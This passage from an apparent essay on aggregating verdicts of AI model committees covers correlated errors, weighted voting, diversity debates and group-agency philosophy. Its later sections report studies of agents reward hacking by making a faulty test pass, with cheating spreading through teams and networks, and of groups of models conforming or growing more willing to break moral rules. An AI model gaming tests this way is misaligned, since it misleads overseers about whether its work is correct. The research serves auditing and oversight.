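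Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Condorcet's theorem gives a limit of zero, but here some error always remains. With members who are right 80 per cent of the time, an unlimited panel is still wrong about 5 per cent of the time if *ρ* is 0.25 and about 14 per cent if *ρ* is 0.6.

Li and Hai measured these correlations for 28 models that checked facts, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Among openly available models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.58 for good cases and 0.60 for bad ones, though the gap can be larger for individual pairs of models. These figures aren't comparable with Kohli's, because latent correlations are usually higher than correlations between records of right and wrong answers.

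Repeated samples from one model usually had a latent correlation near 1, and a majority vote over three samples was barely better than one sample. Self-consistency works much better on maths problems, where wrong answers can differ from one another.

Li and Hai then used half the cases to choose how many approvals a panel should require, and tested the choice on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.3, where lower is better. Accounting for the costs of the two kinds of mistake, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.5. Accounting for correlations as well reduced it to 50.8 and changed the chosen threshold in 41 per cent of cases. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering costs, which a developer can do without estimating correlations.

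### Weighting members by accuracy

Counting every vote equally wastes information if some members are more accurate than others. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that, if members make mistakes independently, the best rule for a question with *K* options gives a member with accuracy *x* a weight of

log((*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)).

With two options, members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have weights of about 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. Two members with an accuracy of 0.8 can therefore outvote one with 0.9, but two with 0.7 cannot. The weighted vote is more accurate than any single member unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined, in which case it is no more accurate than that member. When all members are equally accurate, as samples from one model are, the rule reduces to majority voting.

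Developers often have no answer key for measuring the accuracy of an ensemble's members. If the members' mistakes are independent, developers can instead estimate accuracy from how often the members agree. Suppose three models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 answer many yes-or-no questions. The first and second agree 74 per cent of the time, the first and third 66 per cent, and the second and third 62 per cent. If all three do better than chance, only those accuracies would produce these rates.

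Shared mistakes can make this method's estimates badly wrong. If two of the models are copies with an accuracy of 0.7 and the third has an accuracy of 0.9, the copies always agree with each other and agree with the third model 66 per cent of the time. The method then gives the copies an estimated accuracy of 1 and the third model, which is actually the best, an estimated accuracy of only 0.66. Results on real panels are mixed. When Kohli tried an older method that infers accuracy from agreement, it did slightly worse than a majority vote on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI.

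Ai and colleagues also propose Inverse Surprising Popularity, a rule that uses correlations between answers. It adapts Surprising Popularity, a method for human crowds that picks the answer with the most votes relative to the number expected from the members' other answers. In a crowd, that method can find the right answer even when only a minority knows it. They prove that, in their model, Surprising Popularity gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than majority voting does. Inverse Surprising Popularity uses counterfactual expectations instead and has a provable advantage over majority voting. They report that their methods consistently beat majority voting on three real datasets, including one on maternal health. They also extend the theory to members whose mistakes are not independent. A developer should still test any such rule on questions with known answers, because agreement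 alone doesn't show whether members share knowledge or an error.

### Choosing members that fail differently

A model's writing may be a better guide to its mistakes than the identity of its developer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies together. Replies with similar patterns compress better together than apart. They compared the results with those for randomly scrambled replies to exclude similarities due only to length or character frequency.

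Pairs of models with less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for the models' abilities and for similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Similarity of meaning did not predict shared wrong answers once the patterns were held fixed.

Tieman and Markou also used the measure to pick groups of five models. When at least three models had to agree before the group answered, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones. Some of the reduction probably comes from questions that the more diverse groups left unanswered because their wrong votes were less likely to coincide. Leaving a question unanswered is still useful if a person can look at it. The method's main attraction is that it needs no answer key, so a developer can use it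 to shortlist candidates before testing them.

### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known argument for diverse groups is based on a theorem about search, not voting. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, consider a finite set of solutions, each with a value, and exactly one of them is best. An agent is a procedure that starts from any solution and stops at one that is at least as good. Running it again from its stopping point changes nothing. Agents work in a relay, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none of them can improve the solution.

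The theorem makes three further assumptions. No agent finds the best solution from every starting point. For any solution other than the best, some agent can improve it. And one agent has a higher average result than all the others. A small example with two agents satisfies all of them:

| Starting solution | Agent 1 stops at | Agent 2 stops at | Both in relay stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 1) | C | A | D |
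| B (value 2) | D | B | D |
| C (value 3) | C | D | D |
| D (value 4) | D | D | D |
| Average value | 3.5 | 2.75 | 4 |

Agent 1 is better on its own, but two copies of it still get stuck at C. A team with one copy of each agent always reaches D.

The proof extends this to random groups. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) illustrates it with six agents and a die, where each roll picks an agent. A random group of fifty will almost certainly contain all six agents, and a group with all six always finds the best solution. In 10,000 rolls, the best agent will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, so the fifty best are all copies of that agent. Because that agent sometimes gets stuck, the random group does better. In the slogan "diversity trumps ability", "ability" therefore means a team of identical copies, and "diversity" means a team that contains every available agent,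 including the best.

Thompson, a mathematician, argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two solutions might have the same value, so an agent could move between them without improving anything. If all values differ, the theorem adds little to its assumptions. Thompson also objects to Page's use of the theorem as hiring advice, because an employer cannot hire fifty copies of an applicant.

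This last objection is weaker for AI, since developers can and do run fifty copies of a model. But samples from a language model differ, so a second copy may get past the point where the first got stuck, a possibility the theorem rules out. The theorem also assumes that the relay never accepts a worse solution. This assumption fits agents that improve a program whose speed they can measure, but not a panel of judges with no way to check who is right.

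Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value. Each agent had three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which it tried in turn, moving whenever a step led to a better solution. A team of ten agents chosen at random from the 6,840 possible agents did better than a team of the ten best.

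Thompson reproduced this result but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page measured the difference between two agents by counting the positions in which their step lengths differ. Teams with the highest possible score on this measure did worse than the typical random team. Thompson concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than the benefits of diversity.

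One can reply that the measure is poor because it treats agents with steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they use the same steps. A team can get the highest possible score with only ten of the twenty step lengths, whereas ten random agents use about sixteen on average. In the run that Thompson prints, the ten best agents use only ten step lengths and the random team uses nineteen. This supports the explanation in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* that the best searchers tend to resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

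That explanation depends on the problem. In Hong and Page's simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so being the best agent has little to do with expertise in the ordinary sense. In later simulations where neighbouring solutions had similar values, teams of the best agents did better than random teams. Diverse teams regained the advantage when more steps were available. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

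From this debate, a developer can conclude at most that a team needs members who can improve on one another's work and a way to recognise an improvement. The task also seems to matter. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies of human groups found that diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and individual ability mattered more for difficult technical problems.

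### One strong model or a mixture

Mixing models can easily do more harm than good if some of them are weak. Suppose a model that is right 80 per cent of the time joins two that are right 60 per cent of the time. Even if all three make mistakes independently, their majority is right only 74 per cent of the time. Three samples from the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time even if they always agreed. If the weaker models were right 75 per cent of the time, the mixed panel would be right 86 per cent of the time.

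The strong model is more capable, but copies of it can't correct its typical mistakes. Wood and colleagues show that averaging the answers of copies of one kind of model reduces only random variation, whereas averaging those of sufficiently different kinds can also reduce systematic error. The earlier debate experiments fit this pattern, since mixed groups gained from discussion and groups of copies did not, but the best single model usually still did better.

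In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy (2026) describes a similar conflict in research on Mixture-of-Agents, in which one model combines several models' drafts into a single answer. The method's inventors found that a mixed team did better than any single model. A later group found that drafts from one strong model consistently gave better results than drafts from a mix of models. Maryanskyy suggests that the outcome depends on how well the final step picks out good drafts.

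In this account, the expected quality of the final answer is

*s* × (quality of the best draft) + (1 − *s*) × (average quality of the drafts),

where *s* is 1 if the program always picks the best draft and 0 if it does no better than picking at random. Suppose a strong model's drafts average 7 out of 10. A mixed team's drafts average 6, but the best draft from each team effort averages 8. The mixture is then better only if *s* is above one half. On the Colombian law exam, a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Majority voting there had an *s* of about 0.41 and would have needed about 0.67 to match Gemini.

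Maryanskyy tested the idea on 42 tasks, including coding, creative writing and policy questions. Each team produced three drafts, and judges compared its final answer with one from Claude Opus alone. A score of 50 per cent means the two were equally good.

| Team | How it reached a final answer | Score from original judges | Score from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked a draft | 81% | 61% |
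| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges picked a draft | 93% | 73% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges picked a draft | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The three models voted | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model blended the drafts | 18% | 31% |

The original judges both picked the drafts and scored them, so the last column is more trustworthy. It still shows a benefit from mixing models when judges pick a draft, but none when the models vote. The team that included Haiku, a weaker model, did surprisingly well, but Maryanskyy had not planned that comparison and treats it as exploratory.

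The result for three copies of Opus is weaker evidence than it seems. The baseline answer was itself the best draft from a run that used only Opus, which may explain why the independent judges called every comparison a tie. So Maryanskyy's experiment doesn't establish that repeated samples from one model give judges nothing to choose from. It also didn't test several rounds of blending, which the original Mixture-of-Agents uses.

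### Diverse panels and consistent verdicts

On several linked questions, the differences that make a panel more accurate can also make it contradict itself. Suppose three models judge two premises, *p* and *q*, and the conclusion "*p* and *q*". Both premises are true. Each model judges each premise correctly 70 per cent of the time, its mistakes on the two premises are unrelated, and it always draws the right conclusion from its own premises. The table compares panels whose members share all their judgments, share them on half of the cases, or always judge independently:

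| Correlation between members | Effective votes | Majority right about a given premise | Majorities right about both premises | Majority accepts "*p* and *q*" | Contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 49% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 74% | 55% | 49% | 6% |
| 0 | 3 | 78% | 61% | 49% | 13% |

Reducing the correlation makes the panel more accurate on each premise, but hardly changes how often a majority accepts the conclusion. The premise votes therefore conflict more often with the vote on the conclusion. This matches Kopecky and Betz's simulations, in which the most diverse groups were the least likely to reach consistent verdicts.

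A developer who replaces three copies of one model with three different models can keep the full benefit of the change, and avoid the contradictions, by using the premise-based procedure. Continuing to count only the final verdicts provides almost none of that benefit.

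## Whether a group can hold attitudes its members lack

The premise-based procedure can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects, as in the example of the employee-owned firm whose three workers considered giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, sets out their judgments:

| | Serious danger | Effective measure | Bearable loss | Give up the pay rise |
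|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

With only two premises, the procedure cannot make a group accept a conclusion that all its members reject. Each member who rejects the conclusion rejects at least one premise, so there would be at least as many "no" votes as members. But a premise passes only if fewer than half the members vote against it, so if both premises passed, there would be fewer "no" votes than members. With three workers and three premises, the group can accept a conclusion that all of them reject only if each worker rejects exactly one premise and no two reject the same one, which leaves six possible profiles. If all three premises are true and each worker independently judges each one correctly with probability *a*, the chance of such a profile is 6*a*⁶(1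 − *a*)³, which never exceeds 2 per cent.

The case is rare, but it raises the philosophical question of whose belief it is when the firm believes that it should give up the pay rise and none of the workers believe this.

### The argument for autonomy

Philosophers call beliefs, judgments, desires and intentions attitudes. Anthony Quinton held that a group's attitudes are just a summary of its members' attitudes, so that a group believes something only in the sense that all or most of its members do. List and Pettit defended a different view in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) and in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Their argument has four steps:

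1. A group that acts over time, and answers for its actions, needs consistent attitudes.
2. No acceptable propositionwise rule guarantees consistent attitudes on connected questions.
3. The group's attitude on a proposition therefore cannot always depend only on the members' attitudes on that proposition.
4. In that sense, the group's attitudes are autonomous.

Pettit supports the first step with the example of a political party that decides its policies by majority vote. In March the party promises not to raise taxes, and in June it promises to spend more on defence. In September it considers spending more in other areas.

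| | Raise taxes | Spend more on defence | Spend more in other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no |
| Member B | no | no | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Member A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, Member B would cut defence to pay for other spending, and Member C would raise taxes. Each member's plan is consistent, but the plan produced by majority votes on each issue is not, and Pettit thinks it would make the party a laughing-stock.

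The members of this party never voted on premises, and they may have supported the same policy for different reasons. The problem arises because earlier verdicts limit what the party can consistently decide later. Pettit therefore expects every group with a purpose and a record of past judgments to face a discursive dilemma eventually. The party could sometimes withdraw an old promise, but if it did so every time, nobody would take its promises seriously. It must often let its past verdicts settle new questions, whatever the majority now thinks, a practice Pettit calls "collectivizing reason".

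The second step depends heavily on the word "acceptable". If the workers treat the link between the premises and the sacrifice as fixed, the veto rule would keep the firm's judgments consistent. But a single sceptical worker would then make the firm declare that a serious danger was not serious. In such cases, the second step relies partly on a practical judgment about which rules a working group could tolerate.

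### What the members' judgments settle

Group attitudes supervene on members' attitudes if the group's attitudes cannot change unless the members' attitudes change too. This definition has two readings, and the workers' firm satisfies only one.

Under propositionwise supervenience, a group's attitude on a proposition can change only if some member's attitude on that proposition changes. The premise-based procedure violates this requirement. Suppose new information persuades all three workers that the danger is slight, the measure is useless and the loss is unbearable. They all still oppose the sacrifice, but the firm switches from accepting it to rejecting it.

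Holistic supervenience, which List and Pettit call "setwise", requires only that the group's judgments cannot change unless some member's judgment on some proposition changes. The firm meets this condition, because the workers changed their minds about the premises. List and Pettit accept holistic supervenience, so they don't believe in a group spirit that exists independently of the members.

Even holistic supervenience holds only while the aggregation rule stays the same. With the judgments in the first table, the firm accepts the sacrifice under the premise-based procedure but rejects it under the conclusion-based one. A human group's choice of rule usually reflects what its members accept, whereas an AI committee's rule may be part of a program that none of the models has ever had access to.

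*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006) questions whether holistic supervenience is necessary. It suggests that systematic feedback between a group's rationality and its members' behaviour would probably be enough to make group agency unmysterious.

Other critics think List and Pettit have shown too little. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that their main inference is invalid. List and Pettit conclude that facts about a group are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, because the group's attitude on one proposition often depends on members' attitudes on others. But a rule still determines the group's attitude from those of its members, so anyone who has the workers' votes and knows the procedure can work out the firm's verdict in seconds.

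This objection seems right about prediction from the votes. The best reply is that people often need to explain what a group does without knowing how its members voted. Three workers judging three premises can produce 512 profiles, and the premise-based procedure accepts the sacrifice in 64 of them. Most of the workers support the sacrifice in 22 of these, only one does in 36, and none do in 6. A supplier who knows only that the firm has decided to buy the safety measure can expect an order, whichever of the 64 profiles produced the decision. List and Pettit compare this with explaining a person's behaviour by their beliefs instead of their neurons.

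The reply shows that describing the group's attitudes is useful, but not that those attitudes are more than the product of the members' judgments and an aggregation rule. "Autonomous" therefore has to be read in a weak sense.

### Members who see the contradiction

The premise-based procedure resolves conflicts between judgments mechanically. List and Pettit's book also describes a straw-vote procedure, in which the members resolve conflicts themselves. They take a provisional vote on each question and keep the result if it is consistent with the group's earlier judgments. Otherwise, they identify the conflicting judgments, choose one to reconsider and vote on it again, repeating this until the conflict is gone.

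After four provisional votes, the workers would find that their firm accepts all three premises but rejects the sacrifice. They could accept the sacrifice, or they could keep the pay rise and give up a premise. If each worker nominated the premise they already rejected, the result would be a three-way tie, with A choosing the measure's effectiveness, B the danger and C the bearable loss. They would then have to discuss which premise had the weakest support, or whether they trusted the premises more than their own conclusions.

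The same initial judgments can therefore lead to different results, depending on what the members think and do during the discussion. The result still depends on the members, but it does not supervene on their initial judgments, even holistically.

List and Pettit regard members who take part in such a procedure as parts of a group mind that reflects on its own attitudes. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, replies that all the reasoning takes place in individuals' minds, so there is no need to add a group mind. Moen seems right about where the reasoning happens. But Worker C can vote for the firm to treat the loss as bearable while privately believing it isn't. Explaining that vote requires mentioning a position that C is helping the firm adopt but does not share.

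### Useful fictions and strategic votes

Moen thinks talk of group attitudes can be a useful fiction. It can be a shorthand for what individuals think, a way to give their joint decisions more legitimacy, or a modelling device, as when scholars of international relations treat countries as players in a game. On Moen's view, one should attribute a mind to a group only if its behaviour makes no sense otherwise, but individuals' motives are enough to explain it.

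Strategic voting is central to this argument. Workers who care only about keeping their pay rise can vote against the premises, as an outcome-oriented judge would, and then the strange result in the first table doesn't occur. Moen concludes that the preferences of the members, and of whoever sets the agenda, explain the outcome better than the procedure does.

Strategic voting can also make a group reject something that all its members believe. Suppose three people believe *p*, but two of them want to stop the group from accepting *q*, which would follow from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Those two may vote against *p*, which then fails by two votes to one. An observer who treated the group as an agent would wonder how it missed an obvious truth, when in fact two members knew it and voted against it.

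This is a serious objection to the idea that groups reliably form true beliefs, but it doesn't show that groups have no beliefs. Somebody who believes something out of wishful thinking still believes it. If the group then acts as though *p* were false, its verdict helps explain those actions, even though the members' motives explain the verdict. Moen's example is another case of a group accepting something that no member believes.

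Moen's account can also rather easily fit any result. Moen infers that the workers cared about the premises if they vote honestly, and about the conclusion if they vote strategically. Without separate evidence of what they cared about, the account describes the votes more than it explains them.

The objection is weaker for a committee of models that have no reason to misreport their judgments, but the agenda setter still has influence. If an orchestrating agent rewrites its questions until it gets the verdict it wants, that agent's goal explains the verdict far better than any belief we could attribute to the committee.

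### More than a consistent output

A program could print the same consistent answers every day without believing any of them, so Pettit requires more than consistency. An agent must also keep its attitudes over time, revise them when evidence requires it, and act on them. If it believes *p* and learns that *p* implies *q*, it must tend either to accept *q* or to give up its belief in *p* or in the implication.

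Pettit grants that groups are unusual agents. They have no perception or memory of their own, they make yes-or-no judgments instead of having degrees of belief, and their judgments usually cover only a narrow range of subjects. He does not think these differences disqualify them as agents. He also does not think an agent has to be made of special mental material, since the biological material of a brain is not inherently mental either.

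In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The agent must have states that represent how things are (its beliefs), it must have states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and it must be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

To decide whether a group really has attitudes of its own, List asks whether explaining its behaviour requires attributing them to it. If so, people have a provisional reason to believe the attitudes are real, as physicists do with electromagnetic fields. Firms and states plausibly pass this test, but the pedestrians on a street do not. Neither do villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because their individual attitudes explain what they do. Moen rejects this argument, denying that explaining a group's behaviour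 ever requires attributing attitudes to the group.

List and Pettit assume that a group agent must be rational, and conclude that its attitudes cannot follow from its members' attitudes by simple majority. Flanagan (2017) instead argues that a group's intentions must follow from its members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting, and concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig likewise thinks that a committee's mind "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".

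### Precedents from a divided court

If Ludwig is right, people should be willing to credit a court with a decision without crediting it with a full set of reasons. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests this by examining how later judges treat US Supreme Court decisions. These decisions set precedents, so the judges have to work out what the Court decided and why.

The study concerns cases in which a majority of justices agree on an outcome and on an immediate reason for it, but disagree about what supports that reason. A court of nine might divide like this:

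| | Three justices | Two justices | Four justices | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | yes | no | no | no |
| Second premise | no | yes | no | no |
| Shared reason, which either premise would support | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Outcome | yes | yes | no | yes |

In 1949, five Supreme Court justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue people from Maryland in federal court, but they disagreed about why, so the Court gave no clear explanation for its decision.

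The researchers reasoned that later judges should give the premises as much authority as the shared reason if people treat the Court as a rational agent, but less if people only count votes. They found 16 suitable cases and had enough data on 14. GPT-5 classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers compared how favourably judges cited the shared reason and each premise.

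| Comparison | Shared reason cited more favourably | Equal | Premise cited more favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the premise in the opinion announcing the decision | 9 cases | 2 | 3 |
| With the premise in the other justices' opinion | 11 cases | 1 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that judges treat the Court as a body whose decisions reflect its majorities, not as an agent with a mind of its own. The results support this conclusion, but not strongly. The shared reason did better than both premises in only seven of the 14 cases, and a joint test of whether it tended to do better than both gave a *p*-value of 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

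Another problem with the design is that the shared reason is easier to accept than either premise, because a judge can reach it from either one. Later judges might therefore cite it more favourably even if they ignored the vote counts.

The findings also don't contradict List and Pettit as directly as the researchers suggest. The Supreme Court decides who wins by majority vote and has no procedure that forces it to adopt a premise. A group agent could accept the shared reason without having settled on a basis for it, much as people often remember a conclusion and forget the argument. The study does support the claim that a group can have a definite position on an outcome and none on the deeper reasons. The conclusion-based procedure produces the same result.

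### Samples, standing committees and pipelines

List argues that groups and AI systems raise much the same questions, because both can be goal-directed agents that are not individual human beings. He suggests treating group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. An ensemble of models is both a group and an AI system, so one can apply the same conditions for agency to it. These conditions concern what a system does, and meeting them would not make it conscious.

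| Condition | One vote over samples | Standing committee with a binding record | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can accept something its members don't | only if it votes on premises | yes | yes, if no agent judges the whole question |
| It keeps its judgments consistent | depends on the rule | yes, if something checks new verdicts against old ones | only if the parts cannot conflict or something checks them |
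| Its past verdicts bind later ones | no | yes | within a single run |
| It has a goal and acts on its verdicts | no | yes, if it controls an action | yes, if it carries out a task |

Suppose a program asks a model forty times whether a defendant is liable and reports the majority verdict. The verdict is only a summary of the samples, as on Quinton's view. If the program uses the premise-based procedure instead, it may report a verdict that most samples reject. Even then, the ensemble no longer exists when the next question arrives, so nothing holds it to its answer. Disagreeing with one's members is therefore not enough for having an attitude. (The model that produced the samples may have attitudes of its own, but that is a separate question.)

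A standing committee with a shared memory comes much closer. Suppose three models check a shop's chatbot replies, and a program sends or blocks each reply according to the committee's rulings. In March the committee rules, by two votes to one, that giving a delivery date counts as a promise. In April it rules, by the same margin, that replies must not contain promises. In May the chatbot drafts a reply that gives a delivery date.

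| | A delivery date is a promise | Replies must not contain promises | Block this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Fresh majority vote | yes | yes | no |
| Committee bound by its record | yes | yes | yes |

The committee blocks the reply because of its earlier rulings, although two of its three models would send it. If the developer replaces Model 1 with a model that rejects one of those rulings, every member would send the reply, but the committee will still block it. When the same members judged everything at once, it took three premises for the group to reach a conclusion they all rejected. Two are enough if earlier rulings still bind the committee after its members change.

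This committee has states that represent how things are, and it acts on them. Its goal comes from the developer's instructions, but many human committees also receive their purpose from outside. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) asks how a collection of people can undertake to reason as one unless it is already an agent. This committee avoids that puzzle because a developer can supply the rule that makes it consistent.

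The committee might still not hold attitudes of its own if nobody could change its record of past rulings, because the record would then work more like a rule book than a set of beliefs. Pettit's conditions require the committee to revise a ruling when it meets contrary evidence, and the straw-vote procedure would be one way to do this. The committee also has no lasting attitudes if the program stores past rulings but never consults them.

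The members' judgments are also less stable than in a human group. If every model reads the record before it answers, all three may adopt the earlier rulings, and the committee's attitudes will then match its members'. A difference between the committee's attitudes and its members' may appear only when a developer questions the models without the record. To identify such a committee's commitments, an auditor would need the record and the rule as well as the models' answers.

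It is harder to say whether attributing beliefs to the committee is indispensable. A developer who can read its code and records can explain each ruling without mentioning beliefs. But another AI agent that deals with the committee every day and sees only its rulings may predict them best by assuming the committee believes delivery dates are promises. Moen would call this assumption a useful fiction, while List would count its success as evidence that the belief is real.

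The workers all considered the sacrifice and rejected it, but the members of a pipeline may lack an attitude because they never considered the question. In a legal pipeline, the agent that reads the contract and the agent that reads the emails may have no view on liability. If a simple program combines their findings, the pipeline reaches a verdict that no agent has considered. If a third model draws the conclusion, that model presumably accepts it, so at least one member holds the same attitude as the group.

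Most pipelines carry nothing over from one case to the next, but a long run can have some features of an agent. MAKER passed the position of the disks from one step to the next, pursued a fixed goal and acted on the result of each vote. During the puzzle, it arguably met List's three conditions. But anyone who knew its strategy could predict every correct move without attributing a belief to the system.

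## What an auditor of an AI committee must examine

List and Pettit point out in *Group agency and supervenience* that knowing what a group's members think about a proposition does not generally reveal how the group will judge it. An auditor of an AI committee therefore needs to know more than how each member would answer the question at hand, and how much more depends on the aggregation rule.

Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2015), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, sort rules by how much they use of the members' judgments. Some rules need only the majority's answer to each question, some also need the size of each majority, and others need each member's complete judgment set. The same approach works for the procedures in earlier sections:

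| Procedure | Judgments the auditor needs | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-based | Vote totals on the conclusion | None |
| Premise-based | Vote totals on the premises | How the premises determine the conclusion |
| Sequential priority rule | Vote totals on every question | Logical links between the questions, and their order |
| Distance-based rule (Hamming) | Vote totals on every question | Logical links and the tie-break |
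| Most common judgment set | Every member's complete judgment set | The tie-break |
| Debate, then a vote | Members' judgments after the debate | The voting rule, and the transcript to explain any changes |

An auditor can't predict a verdict from vote totals without also knowing the aggregation rule. In an example adapted from Lang and colleagues, 17 models judge a contract case. Two of the statements they judge each say that the defendant had an obligation and received a reminder of it, in one statement by letter and in the other by phone. As before, the defendant is liable if there was an obligation and the defendant did the action.

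| | Obligation and letter | Obligation and phone call | Action | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 models | yes | yes | no | no |
| 7 models | no | no | yes | no |
| **Yes votes** | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

The majority verdicts conflict. Under the distance-based rule, the defendant is liable, because that result overturns one majority with a margin of five votes, whereas rejecting both reminder statements would overturn two majorities with margins of three votes each, six in total. The ranked agenda rule starts with the largest majority and works down, skipping any verdict that conflicts with those it has already accepted. It accepts the action (13 votes), then finds the defendant not liable (11 votes), and so must reject both reminder statements.

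### Three refusals and an approval

Suppose three models decide whether a software update may go out. It must pass ten checks, and the committee uses the premise-based procedure.

| | Checks the update fails | May it go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Check 2 | no |
| Model B | Check 5 | no |
| Model C | Check 9 | no |
| Committee | None | yes |

An auditor who asks each of the three models whether the update may go out gets three refusals, because each model fails the update on a different check. The committee still approves the update, because it votes on each check separately, and three checks pass by two votes to one while the other seven pass unanimously. To predict the approval, the auditor has to ask every model about every check.

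This pattern was rare with three members and three premises, but it is much more common with longer lists. If a good update should pass all ten checks, and each model independently judges each check correctly 85 per cent of the time, the committee approves the update 53 per cent of the time. In 17 per cent of all cases, the committee approves it even though every model would refuse. The committee is right in those cases, so a clash between the members' answers and the verdict doesn't by itself indicate a fault.

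A distance-based rule can also reject something that every member accepts. Suppose three models investigate a break-in at a warehouse with four cameras, and all three believe it happened. Model 1 thinks the intruder cut the power to every camera, Model 2 thinks the intruder covered every lens, and Model 3 thinks nobody touched the cameras. For each camera, the committee votes on three statements:

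- if there was a break-in, somebody cut the power or covered the lens (accepted 2–1);
- somebody cut the power (rejected 2–1);
- somebody covered the lens (rejected 2–1).

To conclude that there was a break-in, the rule would have to overturn one of these verdicts for each camera, overriding four votes in total. Denying the break-in overrides only three votes, those of the unanimous verdict that there was one, so the committee concludes that there was no break-in. Lang and colleagues show that several other rules can also overturn unanimous judgments. A program can easily flag such cases for a person to review.

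### Members that behave differently in a group

In these examples, an auditor who asks the models enough questions can predict the committee's verdict, because the models give the same answers inside the committee as outside it. Their answers may differ if they can see one another's work in the committee.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested for reward hacking in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a program grades a task. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer it expected.

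Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of its results:

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

Testing the model alone would therefore have been badly misleading about how it behaved in a team. The effect also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, where they could see no teammates' work. Among agents that had seen no teammates' work on either problem, 32 per cent cheated on the second.

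In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw neither the sentence nor any teammates' work. An auditor who tests the right model with slightly different instructions may therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

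Vaid also placed a cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments that changed only what agents saw, because some problems may have been easier to cheat on. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

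All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Groups can also change their members' moral judgments. *MAEBE* (2025) reports that models' individual answers to moral questions did not generally predict the group's answers. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that groups of three became more willing to break moral rules for the greater good.

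### Testing members with simulated peers

An auditor can still learn a lot from one member by showing it different answers from its peers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one of 50 copies of a model, told it what the others thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. Let *m* be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The probability of choosing the first was close to

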